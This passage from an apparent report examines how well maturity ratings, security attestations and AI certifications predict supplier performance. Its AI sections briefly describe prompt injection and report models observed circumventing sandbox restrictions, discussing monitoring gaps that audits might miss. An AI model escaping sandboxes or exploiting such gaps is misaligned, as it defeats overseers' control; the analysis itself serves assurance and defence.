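A level can predict outcomes only if it depends more on the supplier than on who happened to do the appraisal. The critics of 1991 doubted that it did. El Emam and Goldenson (1998), in *SPICE*, set out the standard way to think about this. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences:

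reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

They look for a reliability of at least 0.8, and preferably 0.9 or more.

Suppose that suppliers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 of a level. The typical error in one score is 0.8 × √(1 − reliability), which is 0.36 of a level at a reliability of 0.8. The typical error in the difference between two suppliers' scores is then about 0.51 of a level, so two equally good suppliers would score at least half a level apart about a third of the time. At a reliability of 0.6, this would happen about half the time, and a buyer who chose the supplier with the higher score would often be choosing by chance.

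SPICE, a project to develop an international standard for software process appraisals, tested whether assessors agreed. In each of two trials, an appraisal team split into two groups, which attended the same interviews and inspected the same documents but rated a process separately. The groups gave the same ratings 77% of the time in one trial and 78% in the other. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which compares observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected by chance:

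κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The trials produced kappas of 0.59 and 0.70. In the first trial, the groups would have agreed on about 44% of ratings by chance, so a kappa of 0.59 means they agreed on a bit more than half of the other 56%.

That is decent agreement for two groups judging an organisation, but seeing the same evidence made it easier for them to agree. Separate appraisals would also differ in which projects they sampled and whom they interviewed. Agreement was also lower for high ratings, which suppliers are most likely to advertise. In a wider survey of the SPICE trials, almost 40% of appraisal sponsors thought the results depended too much on the team's expertise and judgement.

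Humphrey and Curtis had reported a much better figure, about 0.9, for the Level 2 and 3 questions in the institute's questionnaire. That figure was Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether answers to different questions tend to rise and fall together. A high alpha is good evidence that the questions concern one underlying thing, but it doesn't show that a second team would record the same answers.

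### Following a process and having one that works

Reviews of defence programmes support ratings less than the academic studies do. The Office of the Secretary of Defense and the armed services sponsored the Tri-Service Assessment Initiative, which examined more than 50 major programmes over about four years. Each programme's results went only to its own manager, so staff had less reason to hide problems than in an audit. In 2004 the initiative's analysts published findings from 23 programmes that its teams had examined consistently. About nine in ten had shortfalls in process performance.

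The analysts distinguished process adherence from process capability. A team has good adherence if it defines and carries out the processes its organisation's standard requires, and good capability if those processes meet the needs of its programme. A maturity level is mainly evidence of adherence.

About half of the programmes had adherence problems. One had created more than 60 cross-disciplinary teams and assigned many people to six or more of them. The teams were responsible for technical decisions but mostly had no authority to make them, and a staff member said "it takes a long time to make a bad decision." On other programmes, managers planned a full set of tests and then cut it when money or time ran short.

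Programmes could have capability problems even when everyone followed the standard. One programme was managing over 20,000 software requirements by hand, which would have been fine for a smaller system. On another, the contractors had not coordinated how they tracked versions, so nobody could be certain which version of the product was being used in each place. Many programmes managed risk mainly for show, and the risks they identified often did not influence decisions.

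Among the programmes without significant adherence problems, 80% still had processes that were unfit for the job. The analysts blamed companies for applying their standard process to every programme without adapting it. An appraisal that checks work against the company's standard can encourage this, because a team that departs from the standard for good reasons has to explain more than a team that follows it.

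These figures come from only 23 programmes. The percentages imply that 12 had adherence problems and that nine of the other 11 had unsuitable processes. Together, those 21 programmes make up the "nine in ten" figure, but only the nine are evidence that a team can follow its processes and still have the wrong ones. Another team of experts might have judged some of those nine differently.

The analysts also did not compare these programmes with ones whose contractors had lower ratings, and those programmes may have been worse. None of the programmes they studied lacked the most basic technical or management processes, a common failing in earlier years, and they credited this to 15 years of process improvement. Ratings may have helped to raise the minimum standard but done little to distinguish between the companies above it.

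### Every site at Level 3

*Use of CMMI in Acquisition Environments* (Gallagher and Adams, 2006) describes in more detail the defence programme on which every contractor site held Level 3 or higher. More than ten contractors, each with its own processes, were working in different places on several million lines of code.

When the programme office appraised the joint team, it found other problems besides the missing and outdated plans. The programme had not defined its engineering and management processes. The team did not properly understand the requirements and could not trace them through to designs and tests. Nobody had settled who did what on the boards that approved changes. Apart from cost and schedule data, the team had no measurements for managing its engineering. Many of these missing practices are supposed to be routine in a Level 3 organisation.

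Each site's rating may still have been accurate. Nobody had rated the joint team, and Gallagher and Adams explain that a level describes how an organisation's next project will probably go, not how a particular project is going. They also warn that the outcome becomes unpredictable when an immature customer pushes a mature supplier to take short cuts.

The programme eventually succeeded, and Gallagher and Adams credit this to early and repeated appraisals of the joint team. The buyer and the contractors used the findings to assign each risk to whichever of them could handle it better. Gallagher and Adams were writing for the institute that owned the appraisal method, and one success doesn't prove much. Still, the useful appraisals were of the programme itself and did not award a level.

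They advise buyers to have each bidder describe the processes it will use on the project, and to make that description part of the contract. The buyer can then check whether the winner is doing what it proposed. This takes more work than reading a level off a certificate, but it gives the buyer evidence about how the supplier is working on the buyer's own project.

Phillips reports that the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors for the department, looked at a large number of programmes and found performance shortfalls in many projects at highly rated companies. Most of the shortfalls were in cost and schedule, not product quality. Phillips suggests that the causes were often outside the supplier's processes, such as a customer changing its requirements. That fits the defect studies, in which maturity helped less when requirements were unclear. The institute's own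 guide for buyers, *Understanding and Leveraging a Supplier's CMMI Efforts* (Elm, Dutton and colleagues, 2007), warned that high ratings alone "do not guarantee program success".

### What certification did for Indian exporters

Indian software companies sold mainly to customers on other continents, who could not easily see how the companies worked. That makes these companies a good test of whether buyers rewarded a certificate. *Contingent Effects of Quality Signaling* compared such companies over several years and found that CMM certification increased a company's exports more if the company offered varied services, was located away from clusters of other software companies, or had few certified competitors.

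The signalling model predicts the effect of competitors, since a certificate that every company holds no longer distinguishes any of them. The effect of location might have a similar explanation. A company in a well-known software cluster may already have had some credibility with foreign buyers, so a certificate added less.

Higher exports show that buyers valued the certificate or that their purchasing rules required it, but not that certified companies earned more per contract or that their customers' projects went better. Export figures are therefore not enough to determine whether buyers were right to pay for it.

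Certified companies also differed from others before they were certified. *Certification in the Indian Offshore IT Services Industry*, which used data from 1997 to 2002, found that companies already more cost-effective and more focused on exports were more likely to seek certification. In a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies, these existing strengths would therefore look like effects of certification.

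### Does it matter whether the rating is the cause?

If well-run companies are more likely to seek a rating, the rating helps buyers identify them, even if getting it changed nothing. This self-selection is therefore not necessarily a problem for a buyer choosing between bidders, but it is a serious one for a regulator thinking of making ratings compulsory. Once every company has to get a rating, having one no longer distinguishes the companies that would have chosen to, so the regulator gains only to the extent that the appraisal improves the weaker companies or exposes them.

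The study of 7,545 defects is the best evidence that improvement itself does some good. It compares a company with its own past, so self-selection between companies cannot explain the fall in severe defects. But that company spent many years on the work, and its customer audited its defect records. A supplier that needs Level 3 by the date of a contract award may be more tempted to improve its documentation than its work.

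Much of the other evidence comes from people with a stake in ratings. The institute owned the model, ran the survey of 56 organisations and published many of the success stories. Its staff also published some of the most damaging evidence, including the account of the programme with every site at Level 3 and the report of shortfalls at highly rated companies. This damaging evidence deserves more weight than the success stories because the institute had little to gain from publishing it.

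The case for choosing bidders by maturity level is weaker than the case for improving processes. The main evidence for it, other than opinion, comes from Air Force contract records, which cover no level above 3. By the 2000s, so many defence contractors had reached Level 3 that the rating no longer distinguished one bidder from another. A low or missing rating was probably still a reason for a buyer to ask questions. Among bidders at Level 3 and above, the buyer would have learned more from asking who would do the work and which processes they would use than from comparing ratings.

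## What have security attestations and authorisations told software buyers?

Most companies that buy software never see a maturity rating. Any appraisal they do see is likely to be about security. In the United States it is usually a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls. The US government has its own schemes, including FedRAMP for cloud services and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) for defence contractors. All of these give a buyer more to check than a maturity level does, and in some cases they give the government grounds to sue.

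### How a SOC 2 examination works

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC 2 in 2011. One of its senior committees sets the criteria after seeking public comment, as AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) explains. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and management chooses which others to include, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria*. None of the five covers how an AI model behaves, which is one reason to pair SOC 2 with a newer AI standard such as AIUC-1.

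The supplier writes a description of the system it uses to serve customers. Management then asserts in writing that the description is fair, that the controls are suitably designed and, in the fuller kind of report, that they worked. The auditor gives an opinion on each assertion. According to AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the controls are judged by whether they gave reasonable assurance that the supplier met its own service commitments and system requirements. A supplier that promises to restore service within four hours therefore needs stronger controls than one that promises three days, but both can get a clean opinion.

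A Type 1 report covers a single date, and the auditor judges only the description and the design of the controls. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated over a period, which is at least three months and typically 6 to 12, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. Testing over a stated period is the main thing SOC 2 adds to a maturity rating. A supplier can advertise a CMMI level for up to three years after the appraisal, whereas a Type 2 report gives the exact months the auditor tested.

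The auditor also describes each test and its result. Suppose a supplier's policy is to remove departing employees' access within a day. The auditor samples 25 departures and finds that two people kept their access for a week. The auditor lists both cases as exceptions in the report, but may still give a clean opinion if, say, another control would have stopped those people from logging in. A buyer who reads only the opinion letter will miss the exceptions.

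An absence of exceptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small sample can miss occasional failures. If the supplier was late in 5% of cases, a random sample of 25 would contain no late case about 28% of the time (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). If it was late in 10% of cases, about one sample in 14 would still contain none.

Management can include subcontractors' controls in the description or leave them out, which is called the "carve-out method". A company that sells a customer service chatbot might carve out both its cloud host and the developer whose model it uses. The auditor would then test the chatbot company's controls but none at the other two companies, even if the buyer's main worry was what happens to conversations once they reach the model's developer. The company may also leave some controls to the customer, such as closing old user accounts. A buyer has to check which controls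 the report leaves to others, get the subcontractors' own reports and carry out the controls assigned to customers.

A clean audit opinion covers a described system, over a period that has already ended, against commitments the supplier wrote, so it does not establish that the supplier is secure. AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who understand the supplier's system and its risks, an understanding the average purchasing department probably lacks. *The Delve Scandal*, a legal article on Mondaq, advises buyers to ask whether the services they depend on are in scope, how old the testing is, what has changed since, and how independent the auditor was.

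The AICPA also offers a broader examination, SOC for Cybersecurity. By default it covers the whole organisation's security programme, and management can't exclude controls that third parties perform. Anyone may read the report, but it doesn't have to describe the auditor's tests and their results, so buyers may get less detail.

### ISO/IEC 27001

An ISO/IEC 27001 audit ends in a certificate instead of an opinion. The international standard mainly concerns how a company manages security. The company must identify its risks, decide what to do about each and keep reviewing the results. The 2022 edition has a reference list of 93 controls, and the company writes a "statement of applicability" explaining which it uses and why. A certification body audits the company in two stages, then returns for a smaller audit each year until the certificate expires after three years.

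This is closer to a maturity rating than a SOC 2 report is. The yearly visits are an improvement on CMMI, but the buyer normally receives only a certificate with a short statement of scope and no list of failed tests. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the company has a working process for managing security risks, though it doesn't show whether a particular control worked at a given time.

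### The allegations against Delve

A detailed report is useful only if someone did the tests. The start-up Delve, which investors had valued at $300 million, makes software that helps companies prepare for security audits. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused it of supplying fake compliance reports to hundreds of customers. DeepDelver claimed in *Delve* to work for a former client and to have examined audit reports that the company had exposed through a publicly accessible spreadsheet.

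DeepDelver's most serious allegations, described in IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), are that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or tests of incident response. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve's "US-based auditors" were fronts for foreign certification mills. *The Delve Scandal*, a post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, reports the allegation that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

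That last figure is less damning than it sounds, because auditors reuse standard wording and many start-ups have similar systems. Test results that an auditor filled in before the client had submitted any evidence would be much harder to explain.

Delve denies the allegations. It says it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the writer called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. On April 3, its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

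Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, has since removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action. Neither the removal nor the lawsuit proves fraud, and the published case against Delve still rests on the leaked documents and an anonymous accuser's reading of them.

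Delve's defence is useful to buyers even if the allegations turn out to be false. If the auditor alone is responsible for the opinion, a buyer needs to know who the auditor is, not just which software company organised the evidence. Buyers could also have compared reports from different suppliers, but few would have had the chance, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and each buyer sees only a handful.

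### FedRAMP makes an official accept the risk

The US government created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to examine the same cloud services from scratch. On the traditional route, a supplier puts in place a set of controls that depends on how much harm a breach could do, with 323 controls for moderate-impact systems. The supplier then hires an accredited third-party assessor to test the controls and report the results, and lists its known weaknesses with a date for fixing each.

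An agency official, not the assessor, decides whether the service is safe enough. The official reads the evidence and, if willing to accept the remaining risk, signs an authorisation to operate. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but each makes its own decision. This is better than a pass mark from an assessor because a named person at the buyer has to take responsibility for the decision. However, later agencies may just copy the first agency's decision.

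Authorisation also begins continuous monitoring. The supplier scans its systems for vulnerabilities and updates its list of weaknesses every month, and an assessor returns every year. The supplier must fix high-risk vulnerabilities within 30 days. An agency can therefore see whether the backlog is growing, which it couldn't learn from a maturity level or an annual SOC 2 report. Because the monthly evidence comes from the supplier itself, it is more useful for catching a supplier that is falling behind than one that is hiding something.

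FedRAMP authorisation was slow and produced a lot of paperwork. In March 2025, GSA, which runs FedRAMP, announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. Suppliers show that they meet a shorter list of "key security indicators", using automated checks where possible, instead of describing every control at length. Pilots began with low-impact services in 2025 and moved on to moderate-impact ones, with wider use planned for 2026. In August 2025, GSA gave priority to AI chat services.

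Automated checks can run every day and are well suited to checking things like whether a database is encrypted. They are much worse at establishing whether an engineer read a change before approving it.

Authorisation also depends on honest answers from the supplier's staff. US prosecutors have charged a former manager at a government contractor over allegedly false statements about compliance with FedRAMP and Defense Department security requirements. The law firm WSGR notes that the indictment neither charges nor identifies the contractor.

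### Why the Defense Department stopped trusting self-attestation

Defence contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified material, such as engineering drawings, which the government calls controlled unclassified information. The Defense Department (which the Trump administration now calls the War Department) requires contractors that hold it to meet 110 security requirements. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) recounts that the department originally accepted contractors' own word that they met these requirements.

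The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) tested this approach. The auditors picked 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen were unsuitable for the audit, for instance because their contracts had expired. The auditors found deficiencies at the other nine, including weak passwords and problems with multifactor authentication. They also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying security before awarding a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

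The nine contractors were not randomly chosen, so the findings can't support an estimate for all 12,000. But strong passwords are among the easiest requirements to meet, so the findings were a good reason to doubt the other claims. The department responded by grading its confidence in each supplier's self-assessment. Its confidence was "low" in the self-assessment alone, "medium" after it reviewed the supplier's security plan and interviewed the supplier, and "high" only after it validated the plan on site.

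The US Department of Defense launched the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. The first version would have required audits of about 221,000 suppliers. After complaints about cost and bureaucracy, a revised version cut the number to about 78,000. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), from the congressional audit office (GAO), describes the revised version's three levels.

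| Level | Information the contractor handles | Security requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, if the information is defence related, an accredited third party, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110 plus 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years |

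Contractors must also affirm every year that they still comply. The levels in the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification reflect how sensitive a contractor's information is, not how mature its processes are, as CMMI levels do. A contractor at Level 1 may therefore be better run than one at Level 3.

### The rollout stalls

The department began a three-year rollout on November 10, 2025. Phase 1 relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2, due on November 10, 2026, would have made third-party assessment a condition of many contracts.

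There were not enough assessors. The Cyber AB, the scheme's accreditation body, had authorised 92 assessment organisations by December 2025. If all 78,000 suppliers needed an assessment every three years, each organisation would have to complete about 280 a year, or more than one every working day. GAO warned that the department had not worked out how to deal with a shortage.

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2 and set up a task force to review the whole programme. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and acknowledged the shortage of assessors, according to Lopez (2026), in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. A September 3 memo directed contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from existing contracts as well as open tenders. Phase 1 and the underlying security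 requirements stayed in force.

MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs a third-party assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The department had earlier estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768. Much of the difference is probably the cost of the security work, which the department left out. If the two newer figures are comparable, removing the outside assessor would still leave about two-thirds of the cost.

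Davies also argued that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that an assessment is only a check at one point in time. Both points are fair, but they apply at least as strongly to a self-assessment, which is also a compliance check and rests on weaker evidence. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that government-led evaluations continue during the pause. For most contractors, though, the department again relies on the kind of evidence in which it had declared low confidence. The Cyber AB told the department that there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party verification. An accreditation body could be expected to say this, but the 2019 audit supports it.

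Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in October. Phase 2 was still on hold when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on November 18. The head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass a Level 2 assessment. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* quotes the same witness as saying the task force had concluded that clearer marking of sensitive information would do most to reduce the number of companies facing such costs. That seems more promising than dropping the assessor, because it narrows the scheme to contractors that handle sensitive information.

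### What a false score can cost

Contractors that assess themselves have one strong reason to be honest. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from a company that knowingly submits false claims for payment. A private whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

The clearest case is MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor that gave the Department of Defense a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It admitted these facts and paid $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

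A company can be liable even without a security breach. In November 2026, the defence and aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle a False Claims Act case, without admitting liability. The government had not alleged a breach. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that consultants had told the companies in 2018 and again in 2024 that they lacked dozens of required controls. The companies' former director of cybersecurity, who brought the case, will receive $2.35 million.

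No maturity level carries legal liability by itself. In the signalling model, liability raises the cost of a good result for a weak supplier that has to lie to get one, but not for an honest supplier. The size of the increase depends on the chance of getting caught. If a company could save $388,600 by skipping the work and would face a penalty the size of MORSECORP's, lying would lose it money on average only if the chance of getting caught were above about 8%. Nobody knows the real chance. WSGR counts eight cybersecurity settlements in 2025, worth almost $40 million in total and not all with defence contractors, while the department has about 200,000 suppliers.

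Enforcement is also slow. MORSECORP's false score stood for 29 months, and an official who relied on it in 2022 got no benefit from the eventual settlement. In both cases, a consultant's honest findings became evidence of what the company knew, which could discourage other companies from seeking outside assessments. The Justice Department tries to counter this by rewarding disclosure. A contractor that reported its own violations and its private equity owner settled together for $1.75 million, and both received credit for cooperating, according to the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

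### Do suppliers with these documents have fewer breaches?

Good evidence on this is scarce. One careful study, by Kwon and Johnson in 2018, looked at US hospitals that had attested to the government that they met standards for electronic health records, including some on security. It matched them with similar hospitals that had not attested and compared how breaches changed in each group. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not keep improving the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose in the short term and fell later. The study found no link between attestation and deliberate breaches by insiders.

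This modestly supports the idea that attestation is associated with better security. But the hospitals were reporting on themselves while adopting new record systems, which is very different from an accountant testing a software supplier's controls.

HITRUST, whose certification is common in US healthcare, has reported yearly breach rates below 1% among the systems it certifies. Without the rate for similar uncertified systems, a buyer can't tell how much certification contributes to the low rate.

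Raw breach counts can make the more secure supplier look worse. If a careless supplier notices two of its ten intrusions and a careful one notices four of its five, the careful supplier will report twice as many. The incident count in the inspector general's 2019 audit has the same problem. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 defence contractors reported 248 security incidents, but a contractor that could not detect intruders would have reported none. Large suppliers are also more likely both to hold a SOC 2 report and to attract attackers.

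CMMC could have produced much better evidence. Contractors already have to report certain cyber incidents to the department, and applying the requirement to different contracts at different times would have let researchers compare newly assessed contractors with similar ones still waiting. With Phase 2 paused, certification depends more on who wants it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78% of contractors surveyed by Redspin, a company that sells these assessments, were still working towards certification or already had it at Level 2. Only 23% of main contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors. Any later comparison of breaches at certified and uncertified contractors will have the same self-selection problem as the studies of Indian exporters.

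## What do certificates and maturity ratings for AI examine?

By late 2026, an AI supplier could buy at least three appraisals that deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages AI. CMMI Artificial Intelligence Maturity (AIM) extends the old software maturity ratings to AI. AIUC-1 is a start-up's standard for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, such as by issuing refunds or editing code.

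| | ISO/IEC 42001 | CMMI AIM | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A company's system for managing AI | The processes of a unit that builds or uses AI | One agent or agent system |
| Evidence | Documents, interviews, sampled records | Documents and interviews from sampled projects | Code, settings and logs, plus simulated attacks |
| Assessor | An accredited certification body | A team under a certified lead appraiser | An auditor, plus AIUC's own testers |
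| Validity | Three years, with yearly audits | Three years | One year, with tests every quarter |
| What the buyer gets | A certificate with a short statement of scope | A maturity level and a disclosure statement | A certificate and an audit report |

### ISO/IEC 42001: how the company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023 and has much the same structure as the security standard ISO/IEC 27001. According to Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the auditor certifies a company's AI management system, not a model or a product. The system is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews the company uses to run its AI work. The company chooses the scope, so a certificate may cover all its AI work or only one service.

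The main clauses require the company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, measure results and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, on subjects such as data, the stages of an AI system's life and relations with suppliers. As with ISO/IEC 27001, the company records its choice of controls in a statement of applicability. A company that builds on another developer's model might reasonably leave out some controls on training data. A buyer needs the statement to judge such omissions, because the certificate doesn't normally list them.

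In the first of the two audit stages, the auditor reads the documents and checks that the company is ready for the second. The company must run the system long enough to produce records, which the auditor samples in the second stage. For example, the auditor might pick three model releases and ask for the risk assessment behind each. The samples give some evidence of daily practice, but the buyer sees none of the detail.

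Accredited certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO. BSI, for example, is accredited by the American, Dutch and British accreditation bodies. According to the accounting firm Sensiba, the American body, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard that sets specific rules for these certifiers, was not published until July 2025. It adds requirements, such as what auditors must know about AI, to the general rules for auditing management systems. The earliest certificates therefore came from certifiers accredited before the final AI rules existed. Those certificates may be good, but a buyer could ask whether a later audit followed the new rules.

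Several large AI companies obtained certificates early. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 that covered four named services, including Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025, and Microsoft followed that March with one for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Amazon's certificate covered only how Amazon manages Bedrock, so a customer using another company's model through the service learned nothing from it about how that company trained the model.

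### CMMI AIM: maturity levels for AI

The CMMI Institute, which ISACA owns, released AIM in July 2026. ISACA had planned a formal launch at a conference on June 23–24, but the institute's *CMMI AIM* product page gave July as the release date. *CMMI launches AI maturity model for governance teams* (Salivio, 2026) reported the launch on July 16.

Like other CMMI appraisals, an AIM appraisal rates an organisational unit, which may build AI, buy it or just use it at work. The model describes three usage scenarios, in which AI helps people make decisions, does the work under human oversight, or works independently. A consultancy whose programmers use AI assistants and a company that sells autonomous agents could both advertise an AIM level, so a buyer has to ask which activities the appraisal team looked at.

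Most of the criteria already existed. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026) lists 276 practices in 31 practice areas. Of these, 126 have new AI content, mostly guidance on applying existing practices to AI. The other 150 are the same for an AI developer as for a developer of payroll software.

According to ISACA, an AIM appraisal must cover only some of the eight CMMI domains: data, security, and either development or services (or both). Safety, the domain that deals with AI-related harm, is optional. A buyer could easily assume that a high AI maturity level covers safety when the supplier left it out.

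The appraisal method is the established one, adapted for AI. According to the CMMI Institute's *Appraisals*, a lead appraiser and at least three other people carry out a full "benchmark" appraisal. A supplier that narrowly misses its target level can fix the gaps and try again within four months. A rating lasts three years, and a supplier can renew it for two years at a time with up to three smaller "sustainment" appraisals in a row, so it could go nine years between full appraisals. The smaller appraisals still cover the whole unit, but only part of the CMMI model.

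Lead appraisers need certification in all the CMMI domains and at least six months' experience of AI adoption, according to the CMMI Institute's *Pathway to CMMI AI Maturity Practice Excellence* (2026). The Institute offers them a one-day course on appraising AI. That may be enough for an experienced appraiser to judge whether staff follow a procedure, but it seems like little preparation for judging whether a procedure for containing an autonomous agent would work.

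The claims of benefit come from the model's owner and its partners. IBM Consulting sponsored the working group that wrote the AI content and was one of three companies appraised in the pilot. Infosys, another of the three, said it had contributed to the content and the assessment method. ISACA presented the pilot as a way to validate that teams can apply the appraisals reliably and consistently. Its announcement gives no figures for how often two teams agreed, although the SPICE trials published such figures in the 1990s.

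The third company, Government Technical Services Corporation (GTSC), described its experience in ISACA's *How CMMI AI Maturity Shaped GTSC's AI Strategy*. The appraisers found that teams across the company were using AI without common rules. GTSC then appointed a chief AI officer, issued its first company-wide AI security policy and turned the findings into a list of tasks with owners. It advised others to use the appraisal to look for gaps, "not a good score". GTSC made these changes before it had a full rating to advertise, as its benchmark appraisal is not due until 2027.

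GTSC also reports that one group finished a modernisation job in about a month using AI, after estimating that it would take three or four months without AI. That figure compares working with AI to working without it, so it isn't evidence about the appraisal. The group might have been just as fast without being appraised.

### AIUC-1: testing one agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The auditors examine a particular agent. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which of its tools and data flows to include.

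An auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts (Sensiba, 2026). One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward customer records. AIUC then decides whether to issue the certificate. The whole process takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that sells AI agents for customer service.

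AIUC accredits the auditors itself. Schellman, an assessment firm, became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. Sensiba gained full accreditation in November, after AIUC staff observed its audit of Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. For ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, separate organisations write the standard, issue the certificates and accredit the certifiers.

A certificate lasts for 12 months, and AIUC must retest the agent at least every three months to keep it valid. This schedule suits a product whose maker may change the underlying model several times a year. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so two certificates issued a year apart may be based on different criteria. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers can look up certified agents in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry.

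The accounting firm KPMG told CFO Dive that its aIQ Capture platform had undergone more than 900 technical tests, which revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. Even if the platform had passed 900 tests without a failure, and the tests were a random sample of the work it would do, its true failure rate could still be about 0.33%. A system that fails that often would pass 900 tests in a row about 5% of the time (0.9967⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With a 0.33% failure rate, a system doing 100,000 tasks a year would fail about 330 times. Simulated attacks are not a random sample of ordinary work, so the real rate could be much lower, or higher if customers or attackers do something the testers didn't think of.

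AIUC also sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders argue that this gives it a reason to test strictly, since it would lose money if certified agents caused harm. A buyer should still check what the policy covers. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A supplier with such a policy could lose its cover by switching to a newer model.

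Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that in October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a promising step, though Desai's firm sells both the examination and the certification.

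AIUC-1 fills a gap in SOC 2 by testing what the agent does. But the supplier chooses the scope of both, so a buyer should check that the SOC 2 report covers the system the agent runs on. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and accepting comments until January 15, 2027. Any changes will not affect the reports that buyers receive today.

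### The same weakness under each appraisal

Suppose a developer tests new coding agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from the rest of its network. Monitoring software raises an alert when an agent tries to get out, but nobody reads the alerts at weekends, and one research team's sandbox isn't connected to the software. Anthropic disclosed this kind of risk for its public offering, and Bloomberg Law quotes the disclosure that models had been observed "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions".

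An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would find this only if the sandboxes fell within the certificate's scope, and a certificate for the developer's commercial chatbot might well exclude them. If they are in scope and the developer has listed escape from a sandbox as a risk, the auditor can ask how staff handled a sample of alerts, and a sample that includes a weekend would expose the problem. The unconnected sandbox is harder to catch because it produces no alerts to sample. The standard may not require logs from it, because the control on event logs lets the company decide which stages of a system's life to log, provided it keeps logs while the system is in use.

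An AIM team would have a better chance of noticing that two research teams work differently, because maturity appraisals assess consistency across projects. GTSC's appraisers found a similar problem. But the AIM team would have to include the right project in its sample. Even then, the finding might be one weakness among many, and the developer might still reach its target level. A buyer who saw only the level would not know about the weakness.

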